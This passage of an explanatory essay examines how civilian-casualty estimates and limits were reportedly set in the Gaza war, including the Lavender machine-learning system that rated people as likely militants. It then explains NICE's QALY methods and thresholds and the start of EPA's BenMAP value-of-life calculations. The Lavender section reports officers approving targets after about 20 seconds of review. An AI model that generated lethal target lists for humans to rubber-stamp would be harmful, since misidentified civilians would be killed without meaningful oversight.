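When displaced families gather in a few buildings, the model makes an error that better phone data would not fix. Suppose a sector has ten buildings, each with 50 prewar residents, and 100 of its 500 people remain. The model assigns 10 people to every building. If the 100 have gathered in two buildings, with 50 in each and the other eight empty, the estimate for every building is wrong even though the sector total is correct.

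Officers often considered bombing a house because a suspected militant seemed to be at home. Families tend to flee or stay together, so if one resident is at home, the others are more likely to be there too. Even an accurate average for the sector would therefore probably underestimate the number of people in such a house.

A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how large the error could be. Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that 52 people were sheltering there when the bomb fell and that at least 42 died. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Nobody has published the estimate that officers saw. The surrounding neighbourhood had largely emptied, and if phone use had fallen by 80%, the model would have estimated about three people in the house. Its estimate could have exceeded 16 only if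 phone use in the sector had risen above its prewar level.

### Choosing which way to err

Officers had better ways to estimate occupancy. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tried to trace the phones of a building's other prewar residents, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, they often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking militants. Several hours could also pass between the assessment and the strike. In one case, according to an official familiar with it, officers last checked on a money changer seven hours before the air force tried to kill him. He had left by then, and the bomb killed two women.

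Deciding how much to check is partly a value judgment, because each hour spent on one building delays another strike. So is deciding what number to enter when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an analyst thinks there are between 10 and 40 people in a house, and an officer may approve a strike that endangers up to 20. Entering 10 lets the officer approve the strike, while entering 40 sends the decision to someone more senior. Too much caution may allow a fighter to survive and attack Israeli soldiers or towns, while too little may lead to a strike that kills a family the officer did not know was there.

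Using an average means treating an overcount of ten people and an undercount of ten as equally bad. The American method uses standard maximum densities, so it tends to overcount. Someone who thinks that killing unseen civilians is worse than losing a chance to strike should also prefer to overcount, though they can't determine by how much from the phone data.

### Lavender and the definition of a target

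The count of civilians depends on an earlier decision about who is a militant. +972 Magazine describes Lavender as a machine-learning program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. The program learned from data on known members and searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, suggests such characteristics as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing a war also do.

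A rating becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number depended on where officers "set the bar". On days with too few targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative also included police and civil defence workers. If B. is right, pressure for more targets changed who counted as a militant, without any new information about the people concerned.

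The magazine's sources say the army approved wide use of the ratings after checking several hundred by hand and finding 90% correct. If that rate applied to all 37,000, the list would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. A lower threshold would probably raise the share of errors. A misidentified man counts as the target of the strike, so the estimate of civilian casualties leaves him out. Killing him and the relatives beside him brings no military advantage.

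The IDF (2024), Israel's military, describes Lavender very differently in an account last updated in October 2026, calling it a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says that an analyst must identify each target and may not rely on the database alone. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military also denies using any AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which, according to Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists".

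The dispute over how analysts used the list may be partly about the difference between rules and practice. Kingsley found that some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the listing alone.

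B. also defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument deserves some weight, since an angry person can easily judge worse than a program. But for civilians, the system should be compared with a trained analyst who has time to check. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

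### The reported limits

The Israeli limits worked somewhat like the American NCV, since an officer who wanted to exceed them needed permission from above. Kingsley describes four levels, which allowed 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October made the highest level standard and gave mid-ranking officers the authority to use it. The two investigations report the following limits:

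| Period or target | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | 20 per strike | Kingsley |
| Junior militants, first weeks | 15 or 20, depending on the source | +972 Magazine |
| All strikes together, 8–10 October | 500 per day | Kingsley |
| Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, from 5 November | 10 without special permission | Kingsley |
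| Some senior commanders | More than 100, with approval from above | Kingsley; +972 Magazine |

The two accounts agree on a figure of about 20, which makes it fairly credible. The details are less certain. B. recalled a limit of 15 that fell to five after the first week and then rose again. Another officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while a third said the permissive policy held for most of his service. According to Kingsley, by late January 2024 officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 people, except those on the most senior commanders.

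A senior officer told the Times that the military changed its rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. In its official reply, the military cited the scale of the attack and Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians. These reasons are relevant because a greater threat can increase the military advantage of a strike, and under the law a greater advantage can justify more harm. But they do not make the people in a building any less vulnerable, so the change from 5 to 20 reflects a new view of how much harm to accept.

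Unlike the other limits, the daily limit of 500 applied to the total number of civilians endangered across all strikes. It would have allowed 25 strikes a day at 20 civilians each. Officials called it a precaution to cap the number of strikes, though Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the West Point military academy, warned that officers could read it as a quota. The military removed it after two days, leaving no limit on the total. An officer could then keep to 20 civilians in every strike and still endanger thousands by approving hundreds of strikes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

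The number of people an officer may endanger also depends on the accuracy of the occupancy estimate. If the model counts only half of the people present, a limit of 20 lets an officer endanger 40. Halving the limit to 10, as the military reportedly did for some strikes in November, would still allow 20. An overseer who knows the limit but not the model's error cannot tell how many people an officer may endanger.

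### Whether an average can justify a strike

Just Security calls this method "statistical proportionality" and argues that the military's use of it broke the law. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including gathering information they can reasonably get. Gaza is about 25 miles long, and Israeli drones watched it around the clock, so the military could usually have looked at a building before bombing it. Israel's own Supreme Court had required thoroughly verified information for targeted killings. After a 2002 strike on the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh killed 14 bystanders, an Israeli government commission concluded that a proper examination of the expected harm might have prevented the attack.

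The military has not publicly defended the model in detail, but Just Security suggests possible defenses. Better information may have been impractical to get in the first weeks, and a rough estimate is better than none. Hamas also made precautions harder by operating among civilians. Statistical estimates can also be more accurate than intelligence reports. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245.

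The tank example supports using statistics to estimate a total. A commander estimating how many people remained in a whole sector might reasonably rely on phone data. But proportionality applies to each attack, and in the earlier example of ten buildings, an officer could not learn from a perfect total which two were full. With a limit of 20, all ten buildings would pass on an estimate of 10 people each. An accurate count of each building would have stopped the strikes on the two that held all 100 people.

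The argument about time is stronger, but it depends on the pace of the campaign. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. At that rate, an extra hour of checking per target may well have been impossible. Fewer strikes would have left more time to check each target. Whether the military could reasonably have carried out fewer depends on how much danger the delay would have caused, and how much of that danger Israel should have accepted to protect people in Gaza.

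Using averages to estimate occupancy requires evidence that the averages are accurate. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its reviews of strikes. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly inaccurate assessments, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. In its statement to the Times, the military did not answer questions about the model. It has said elsewhere that it uses various methods to estimate civilian harm. No public record shows how many strikes relied on phone data alone.

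Just Security accepts that no treaty clearly requires a casualty count after each strike. It proposes keeping the model, checking its estimates with drones and other intelligence before an attack, and correcting it with casualty counts from past attacks. That seems sensible, since it would preserve some of the speed. Even with accurate estimates, someone would still have to decide how many deaths to accept.

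### Fixed limits and military advantage

The law sets no numerical limit on civilian casualties. In the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026), Oded Hen argues that critics cannot prove Israel broke the law by pointing to the overall ratio of civilians to fighters killed. Proportionality depends on what a commander could reasonably know about a particular attack, and on what that attack would achieve. Hen's reasoning also counts against treating a fixed limit as sufficient grounds for a strike, because an attack that stays below a limit of 20 could still be disproportionate.

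Lawyers who advise soldiers have good reasons to want a numerical limit on civilian harm. Before deploying to Iraq as an American military lawyer, Wright asked a panel of experts what "excessive" meant. He recalls in *'Excessive' ambiguity* (2012) that their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely unreasonable. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, complained that he needed numbers to instruct soldiers. Without a limit, two officers could treat identical families very differently, and an overseer would have no standard to hold them to.

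A limit can serve this purpose if officers still weigh each strike that falls below it. The military says they do, and that assessments are never made "categorically". +972 Magazine's sources say officers did not do this for junior militants, and applied the same limit whatever the man's rank or importance. If the military is right, the limit of 20 civilian deaths determines who may approve a strike. If the sources are right, it is close to an implied exchange rate, because officers treated killing any junior militant as worth up to 20 civilian lives.

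Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that military advantage and lives can be measured on the same scale, but commanders still have to choose between them. Refusing to write down an exchange rate between the two may avoid false precision, but it also makes the pattern of commanders' choices harder to examine.

The more weight an army gives to its own soldiers' safety, the more civilian deaths its commanders can call proportionate. Australia and New Zealand have declared that "military advantage" includes the security of attacking forces. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, two Israeli writers on military ethics, argue that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. However, bombing a house instead of sending troops moves danger from soldiers to civilians.

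### Should children weigh more?

Limits like these count every civilian as one. In *Collateral kids* (2024), Provost and Wijenayake argue that international law requires commanders to give a child's death more weight than an adult's when they know, or could reasonably know, that children are present. Blasts injure children more severely, children depend on others to escape, and the Geneva Conventions already give them special protection. The law also gives some objects more weight than others, such as a historic bridge over an ordinary one. In interviews, soldiers and military lawyers from five countries described widely different practices, but none seemed indifferent to children. A former Israeli military lawyer said that targeted killings once followed a basic rule against killing children, though Provost and Wijenayake say the war in Gaza has since changed how officers assess such harm.

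They propose no figure. Suppose a child counts as two adults, and a house holds four adults and six children. The weighted total is 4 + (6 × 2) = 16, compared with an unweighted total of 10. If the limit is 10, the house is within it when everyone counts equally but exceeds it when children count double.

Most legal experts have assumed that all civilian lives count equally. Some fear that if the law gives certain civilians more weight, officials will start to claim that others deserve less. Another objection is that this would be unfair to men, whom armies already suspect more readily. Provost and Wijenayake reply that extra weight for children takes nothing from anyone else and only makes commanders reconsider more attacks. This is true if the casualty limit stays the same. But if officials raised it from 10 to 16 to avoid losing strikes, an attack on a house with 16 men inside would fall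 within the limit, and the men would be worse off even though their own weight hadn't changed.

Commanders would also need to know who is a child. In 2010, American analysts in Florida who were watching drone footage from Afghanistan reported possible children near three trucks, then changed the description to "adolescents". One later gave the age range for adolescents as 7 to 13 and said that in war "they're considered dangerous". The strike killed 16 to 23 people, all civilians according to the military's own investigation. An Israeli military lawyer told Provost and Wijenayake that officers ask whether someone looks like a child, so a 16-year-old may count as an adult. The phone model gives no information about age, because it only multiplies the number of prewar residents by the share of phones still working. An analyst who wanted to count children double would first have to find out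 how many were in the house.

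## Quality-adjusted life years and the price of a year of health

Health economists usually count years of life, whereas military casualty limits count people. They calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying years of life by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. QALYs let an official compare a cancer drug that adds six months of life with an eczema cream that relieves discomfort but doesn't extend life.

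The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise England's National Health Service (NHS) on new medicines. A drug company submits evidence and an economic model, and an independent committee decides whether the health gained justifies the cost. If the committee recommends the drug, the NHS normally has to fund it within three months. NICE sets out the standard inputs in a public manual, so anyone can look up most of the value parameters, which is rarely possible with casualty limits. Prices are harder to find because companies can offer the NHS confidential discounts, so outsiders can't reproduce the final cost per QALY for those drugs.

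Suppose a new drug extends patients' lives by two years and costs £30,000 more than their current care. The committee's decision depends on how healthy those two years are and on several choices about how to count them.

### Describing health

NICE prefers to measure adults' health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients choose one of five levels for each, which gives 3,125 possible health states. A carer answers for patients who can't describe their own health.

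Choosing the EQ-5D's five topics is a value judgment about which parts of health matter. Someone going deaf can report the hearing loss only through its effect on topics such as usual activities or anxiety. NICE accepts other measures if a company can show from published research that the EQ-5D misses something important about a disease, and it relaxes this standard for rare diseases.

### Turning answers into weights

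Researchers get a weight for each health state by asking members of the public to trade length of life for quality, a method called time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living in a certain state for ten years and then dying, and asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, the weight is 7/10, or 0.7.

Some people would rather die at once than live in the worst health states, so the method must allow weights below zero. The interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years and asks how many years of full health alone would be as good as all twenty. Someone who answers six would give up four good years to avoid the ten bad ones. The weight is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

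*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes the interviews behind the weights that NICE now uses, which were held with 1,200 adults, mostly by video call. Each person valued ten health states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a society of health economists. The interviews covered 102 states, and the weights for the other 3,023 came from a statistical model.

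Patients describe the health state, but the general public decides how bad it is. The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the NHS and that anyone may one day need it. But most of the people interviewed have to imagine the state they are valuing. People who have lived with a disability for years often rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect, so weights based on patients' answers would probably be higher for many conditions. Interviews can measure this gap, but deciding which group's answers should count is a value judgment.

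The weights also depend on how researchers run the interviews and fit the model. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, produced a set for England in which 5.1% of states were worse than death, compared with more than a third in the set from the 1990s. NICE declined to use it after an independent review criticised some of the interviews and the modelling, though researchers still dispute those criticisms. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied all three sets to the answers that the same 7,169 adults gave in a 2017 health survey, after converting the answers to fit the oldest set:

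| Set of weights | Worst possible state | Average adult | Adults with a weight below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990s | −0.594 | 0.833 | 1.4% |
| England, 2018 | −0.285 | 0.885 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2026 | −0.567 | 0.891 | 1.2% |

About one adult in 200 is in a health state that counts as better than death under the 2018 weights but worse than death under the 2026 weights. The survey left out people in care homes, so the real share of adults in states worse than death is probably higher under every set of weights.

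Cheng and colleagues also cite critics who doubt that such answers can be compared and added across people. If one person would give up five years of life to avoid a health state and another would give up none, the average of two and a half years matches neither person's answer.

### From weights to a cost per QALY

The analyst multiplies the time in each state by its weight and adds up the results. The cost per QALY, which economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, is

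(cost of new treatment − cost of current care) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care).

The committee compares a drug's cost per QALY with a threshold. Since April 2026 NICE's standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a drug below the old range should normally pass, while one inside it needs other points in its favour, such as solid evidence or real innovation.

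NICE also asks for the net health benefit, which is the QALYs gained minus the cost divided by the threshold. If patients spend the two extra years at a weight of 0.9, the drug gains 1.8 QALYs. At a weight of 0.5 it gains 1.0:

| | Weight 0.9 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Cost per QALY | £16,700 | £30,000 |
| Net health benefit at £25,000 per QALY | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Net health benefit at £35,000 per QALY | +0.9 | +0.1 |

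At a weight of 0.9 the drug passes easily. At 0.5 its switching value is £30,000 per QALY, in the middle of the current range, so the committee has to use its judgment.

### Which costs count, and when

NICE counts only costs to the NHS and publicly funded social services. The standard analysis leaves out productivity, so it gives a drug no credit for helping a patient return to work. Including wages would favour treatments for people of working age over those for pensioners. The health of unpaid carers can count, but NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that only 4% of its standard drug appraisals up to 2022 included it.

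The manual discounts both costs and health at 3.5% a year. This hardly affects a drug that adds two years, but it matters a great deal for a one-off treatment that benefits a child for life. Suppose a £1m gene therapy gives a child 50 more years in full health. At 3.5%, those years are worth about 23.5 QALYs, which works out at £42,600 per QALY. At 1.5%, they are worth 35 QALYs, or £28,600 per QALY, so lowering the discount rate is enough to move the therapy from above the range to inside it.

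A committee may consider the 1.5% rate if patients would otherwise die or have very severely impaired lives, if the treatment is likely to restore them to full or near-full health, and if the benefits should last a very long time. NICE (2022) found evidence for using 1.5% everywhere but kept 3.5%, citing related issues outside its control. One was the threshold, which NICE might have had to lower because a lower rate makes many treatments look better while the NHS budget stays the same. According to *NICE's Discounting Review* (O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe, 2021), an agreement between the government and the drug industry was an obstacle to lowering it.

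### Extra weight for severe illness

By default, NICE gives a QALY the same value whoever receives it. The main exception is severity. Wailoo (2024) explains in *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* that in January 2022 NICE replaced its extra weight for end-of-life treatments with one based on how much future health patients lose under current care. Analysts measure this loss, called the shortfall, by subtracting the discounted QALYs that patients can expect from those of similar people without the condition.

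| QALYs lost | Share of expected QALYs lost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

Patients qualify for the higher of the two multipliers. The share matters mainly for older people, since an 80-year-old who could expect only eight more QALYs can't lose 12.

A multiplier of 1.2 reduces the cost of the two-year drug at a weight of 0.5 from £30,000 to £25,000 per QALY, and a multiplier of 1.7 reduces it to about £17,600. The child in the gene therapy example would probably qualify for 1.7, which reduces £42,600 to about £25,100 without any change in the discount rate. Because the multiplier is 1.2 for a loss of 17.9 QALYs and 1.7 for a loss of 18, a small difference at the cut-off can let the company charge about 40% more for the same benefit.

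The multipliers are supposed to reflect public opinion, but survey results depend on what people are asked. Time trade-off questions are about the respondent's own health. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that when surveys ask instead how the NHS should divide its money, many people prefer improving the lives of dying patients to extending them. OHE, a research organisation founded by the drug industry's trade body, says its own research shows that the current multipliers don't match public preferences. Even if they did, a majority could favour the wrong patients, so opinion surveys are at best part of the case for any multiplier.

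### What the 2026 weights changed

NICE adopted the new EQ-5D weights on 27 August 2026 for new appraisals of adult treatments. Compared with those from the 1990s, they give more importance to anxiety, depression and usual activities, and less to mobility and self-care. They also put most mild and moderate states closer to full health. Before the change, NICE commissioned researchers to recalculate 39 earlier decisions:

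| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +14% | −12% |
| Other conditions, extends life | +10% | −9% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | −37% | +59% |

The survey averages help explain this pattern. The average adult's weight rises from 0.833 to 0.891, so an extra year of life at that level is worth 7% more. But a treatment that restores the average adult to full health now gains 0.109 QALYs a year instead of 0.167, or 35% less.

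A 59% increase would raise a drug's cost per QALY from £20,000 to about £31,800. NICE warns that the 59% figure comes from only ten appraisals. It also expects little effect on patients' access, partly because a small price cut can offset a change in a small QALY gain. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026), who works for the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, is less confident. The ABPI's own review of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an interest in resisting price cuts, but both the ABPI and NICE found that the effect depends on the type of treatment.

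NICE said that those who might lose out include people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, and that those who would gain include people with cancer. It promised briefings and training for committees, and justified the change by saying that the new weights are more accurate. The new weights probably do reflect the British public's current preferences better. But, as Cheng and colleagues point out, such weights have no external gold standard. A survey of preferences also can't show that people with multiple sclerosis should have a weaker claim on the NHS than they had in July.

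### The disability objection

Suppose the two-year drug treats a heart condition. Some patients have a weight of 0.9, and others have a weight of 0.5 because of a lifelong disability that the drug doesn't affect. If the drug costs £40,000, the cost per QALY is about £22,200 for the first group and £40,000 for the disabled patients. A committee that judged the groups separately could recommend the drug for the first and refuse it to the second, though both would live two years longer. The philosopher John Harris, in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), called this double jeopardy, because people who already have a disability also get lower priority for life-extending treatment.

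Negative weights make the problem worse. Two extra years at −0.2 count as a loss of 0.4 QALYs, so a drug that saved the patient's life would count as harmful even if it were free. Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* includes a chapter on the ethics of states worse than death, titled "The QALY is ableist". The weight comes from other people's answers, and the patient may want to live, though some patients may find life unbearable.

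In NICE's defence, it appraises drugs for medical conditions and doesn't rank individual patients. If it recommends the heart drug for everyone with the condition, disabled patients get it too. This defence works when the disability is unrelated to the disease, but not when the disease causes the disability. Every patient who takes a life-extending drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy has the condition, so any low weight applies to all of them.

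Two other rules can add to the disadvantage. NICE includes the cost of caring for the condition during the years that a drug adds. If that care costs £20,000 a year and the patient's quality weight is 0.5, each extra QALY costs £40,000 even if the company gives the drug away. NICE lets committees consider a second analysis without such costs. NICE can also use a discount rate of 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%, but only when patients return to full or near-full health. Fifty years in full health at the lower rate are worth 35 QALYs, while 50 years at a quality weight of 0.5 and the standard rate are worth 11.7, a third as many even though the weight is half as large.

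Low weights also help disabled people, which is probably the best reply to the objection. A treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 for two years gains 0.8 QALYs. If NICE entered 0.9 for every disabled patient to value their lives equally, the same treatment would gain no QALYs, and the NHS would have no measured benefit to justify buying it. NICE can't use a single weight both to value extending every life equally and to measure how much a treatment would improve it.

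### Equal-value life years and American law

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, tries to avoid this dilemma with the equal-value life year. Its analysts give the same weight to every year of life that a drug adds, whatever the patient's health. That weight is close to the average for the general population. In the years the patient would have lived without the drug, they count improvements in the usual way.

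With a common weight of 0.9, the £30,000 drug gains 1.8 equal-value life years for each group in the heart example, at a cost of £16,700 per equal-value life year. No added year can count as a loss. But the method ignores differences in health during the added years. If one drug gives patients two more years in constant pain and another gives them two more years without it, both gain 1.8. A buyer using this method would have no reason to pay more for the second drug, though nearly every patient would prefer it.

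The total can also depend on the order in which drugs arrive. If a drug first adds two years at a weight of 0.5, it gains 1.8 equal-value life years. If a later drug raises those years to 0.9, it gains another 0.8, because patients would already live those years without it. Together the two drugs gain 2.6, while a single drug that did both would gain only 1.8. The institute publishes equal-value life years next to ordinary QALYs, so a buyer can at least see when the two disagree.

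American law restricts how QALYs can be used. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first plan to rank treatments for poor patients, partly because its survey-based ranking seemed to undervalue disabled people's lives. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays for, and places a similar ban on a research institute that the act created. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but bars it from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

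These laws prevent an official from openly refusing a drug because its users are disabled. That protection has some value, but it doesn't remove the trade-off, because any price Medicare agrees to pay for a drug that adds two years of life still implies an exchange rate between money and years of life.

### Two meanings of a threshold

A threshold of £30,000 per QALY can mean that society is willing to pay up to £30,000 for a year of full health. The Treasury's 2022 Green Book put that willingness to pay at £70,000, more than twice the top of NICE's range at the time.

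The threshold can also mean the amount of NHS spending that produces one QALY elsewhere. The NHS has a limited budget, so £30,000 for a new drug is £30,000 less for nurses, operations or older medicines. If other patients lose one QALY for every £15,000 diverted from their care, they lose two QALYs when the NHS buys the drug. In this sense the threshold is a factual estimate that data could correct, though using it still involves the value judgment that a QALY lost by one patient counts as much as a QALY gained by another.

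Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) made the best-known estimate, in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold*. They compared 2008 spending with deaths across England's 152 local health bodies, disease by disease. A simple comparison would mislead, because sicker areas get more money and also have more deaths. So they looked at differences in spending predicted by local characteristics, such as the number of unpaid carers, which they assumed had no direct effect on deaths. They then converted the deaths avoided into years of life, and those years into QALYs.

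The central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, with an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000. At £12,936 per QALY, spending £30,000 on the new drug deprives other patients of about 2.3 QALYs. The drug gains at most 1.8 QALYs, even if every patient who takes it has a weight of 0.9, so buying it would reduce the nation's health.

Economists at OHE criticised an earlier version of the study in 2013, mainly because the result depended on so many assumptions. The researchers had usable death rates for only some diseases, so they had to assume that spending improves quality of life roughly in line with its effect on deaths. This is a weak basis for services such as mental health care, where much of the benefit has little to do with survival. The method also fails if the local characteristics affect deaths other than through spending. The York-led team replied that their choices, if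 anything, made the figure too high.

The criticisms make the exact figure doubtful, and the NHS has changed a lot since 2008. But the true figure would have to be more than twice the estimate to reach even the middle of the current range. At £26,000 per QALY, spending the £30,000 on the drug would deprive other patients of about 1.2 QALYs, so the drug would be worth buying at a weight of 0.9 but not at 0.5.

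When the NHS spends money on a drug instead of other care, the patients who lose out are hard to identify. A patient whom NICE refuses a drug can talk to a newspaper, but someone who dies because a hospital had one nurse too few will probably never know that a drug purchase contributed. *NICE’s new methods* criticises the institute's exceptions for special cases, arguing that exceptional treatment has become normal. Each exception may be reasonable on its own, but all of them take money from other patients' care.

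### Why the threshold rose

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's threshold range would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the first increase since ministers created NICE 26 years earlier. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year, on top of about 70. Inflation had reduced the real value of the old range for two decades, which is a fair argument for raising it if the threshold measures willingness to pay. If it measures health lost elsewhere, the case for raising it depends on evidence that NHS spending had become less productive.

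The announcement relied on neither argument. NICE's chief executive said that the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy". pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* reported the increase alongside an agreement with the United States to eliminate tariffs on medicines. *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, a critical blog post by occamresearch, argues that the trade talks caused the increase. The timing and the stated purpose make this plausible. NICE's standard analysis gives a drug no credit for helping a patient return to work, yet the government raised the price of a QALY partly to help the drug industry.

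Ministers also changed who controls the threshold. NICE could not apply the new range until the health secretary directed it to, and NICE said that the department had proposed new regulations to allow such directions. An elected minister is arguably the right person to decide how much the country spends on health, but the power also lets a minister trade patients' health for other goals by changing a threshold that few voters have heard of.

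The higher range applies only to technology appraisals, the process NICE uses for most new medicines. NICE has not extended it to clinical guidelines and will not routinely reopen earlier refusals. It keeps a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for drugs for extremely rare diseases. The NHS therefore pays different prices for a QALY, depending on how rare the disease is and whether the benefit comes from a new drug or from other care, such as better physiotherapy.

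Estimates of the effect differ partly because they cover different people. The ABPI calculates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reports in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, but this industry estimate includes only the patients who gain. The Workers Revolutionary Party's *Trump drug deal set to cost £45bn and 229,000 lives* (2026), an article in a party newspaper, cites a British Medical Journal analysis of the whole trade agreement. The analysis put the cost to other NHS services at almost £45bn and the number of avoidable deaths in England at more than 229,000 by 2036, or roughly one death for every £196,000. Any such death toll depends on an estimate of what the NHS would otherwise have achieved with the money, so it shares many of the uncertainties in the £12,936 figure.

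In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to examine whether the agreement was value for money. According to Bone (2026) in *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*, they complained in their letter that there was no comprehensive assessment of the agreement's impact. By then the higher threshold had been in force for five months.

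## The value of a life in US regulatory software

NICE counts the years of life that a medicine adds, but American regulators usually count the deaths that a rule prevents. They multiply that number by the value of a statistical life (VSL), a price for preventing one expected death that economists derive from small changes in risk across many people. For air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this calculation with a free program called BenMAP. The estimated benefits depend heavily on the VSL. *Value of Statistical Life*, a synthesis of seven earlier reviews, cites an EPA finding that avoided deaths make up 85% of the dollar value of the benefits of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

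### From cleaner air to deaths avoided

EPA's *Environmental Benefits Mapping and Analysis Program User's Manual* (2026) sets out the steps. The user supplies two maps of pollution, one without the rule and one with it, because BenMAP can't predict how a rule will change the air. The program subtracts one map from the other and matches the difference with census data. It assumes that everyone in a grid cell breathes that cell's average air. For each cell it then applies a formula, typically

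ΔY = Y₀ × (1 − e^(−β × ΔC)) × P

Here ΔY is the number of deaths avoided in a year, Y₀ is the share of people who die each year without the rule, ΔC is the fall in pollution, and P is the number of people exposed. The coefficient β comes from studies that compare death rates at different levels of pollution.

Suppose a rule lowers fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, by 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre. It affects 10 million people, of whom 1% die each year, and β is 0.005, so each extra microgram raises the death rate by about 0.5%. The number of deaths avoided is

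0.01 × (1 − e^(−0.005 × 0.2)) × 10,000,000 ≈ 100.

These inputs are factual, but the prices that BenMAP applies next are another matter. Some of its defaults, in 2015 dollars, are:

| Health effect | Default value |
|---|---|
| Death | $8,132,666 |
| New case of dementia | $276,741 |
| New case of asthma | $182,681 |
| A day of coughing or wheezing, child | $219 |
| A day of coughing or wheezing, adult | $115 |
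| One use of an inhaler | $0.35 |

The values for a death and for a day of coughing are based on what people would pay to avoid them, an amount that can reflect the suffering. The values for dementia and asthma include only costs such as medical care, informal care and lost earnings. EPA acknowledges that counting only costs probably understates the harm, perhaps substantially, because it leaves out pain.

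If the user selects no price for an illness, BenMAP omits that illness from the monetary total. It doesn't estimate damage to ecosystems or visibility. It values a lost working day at the county's average wage, so a lost day adds more to the total in a rich county than in a poor one, but a death adds the same amount in both.

### What people pay for a little more safety

EPA gives a simple example of how to derive a VSL. If people would pay an average of $1,000 each to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10m.

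The invented rule avoids 100 deaths among 10 million people, which reduces each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $12m, the average person would pay $120 for that reduction, so the total benefit is $1.2bn. If the rule costs $1bn, or $100 per person, it passes, because people would pay more for the extra safety than the rule costs them.

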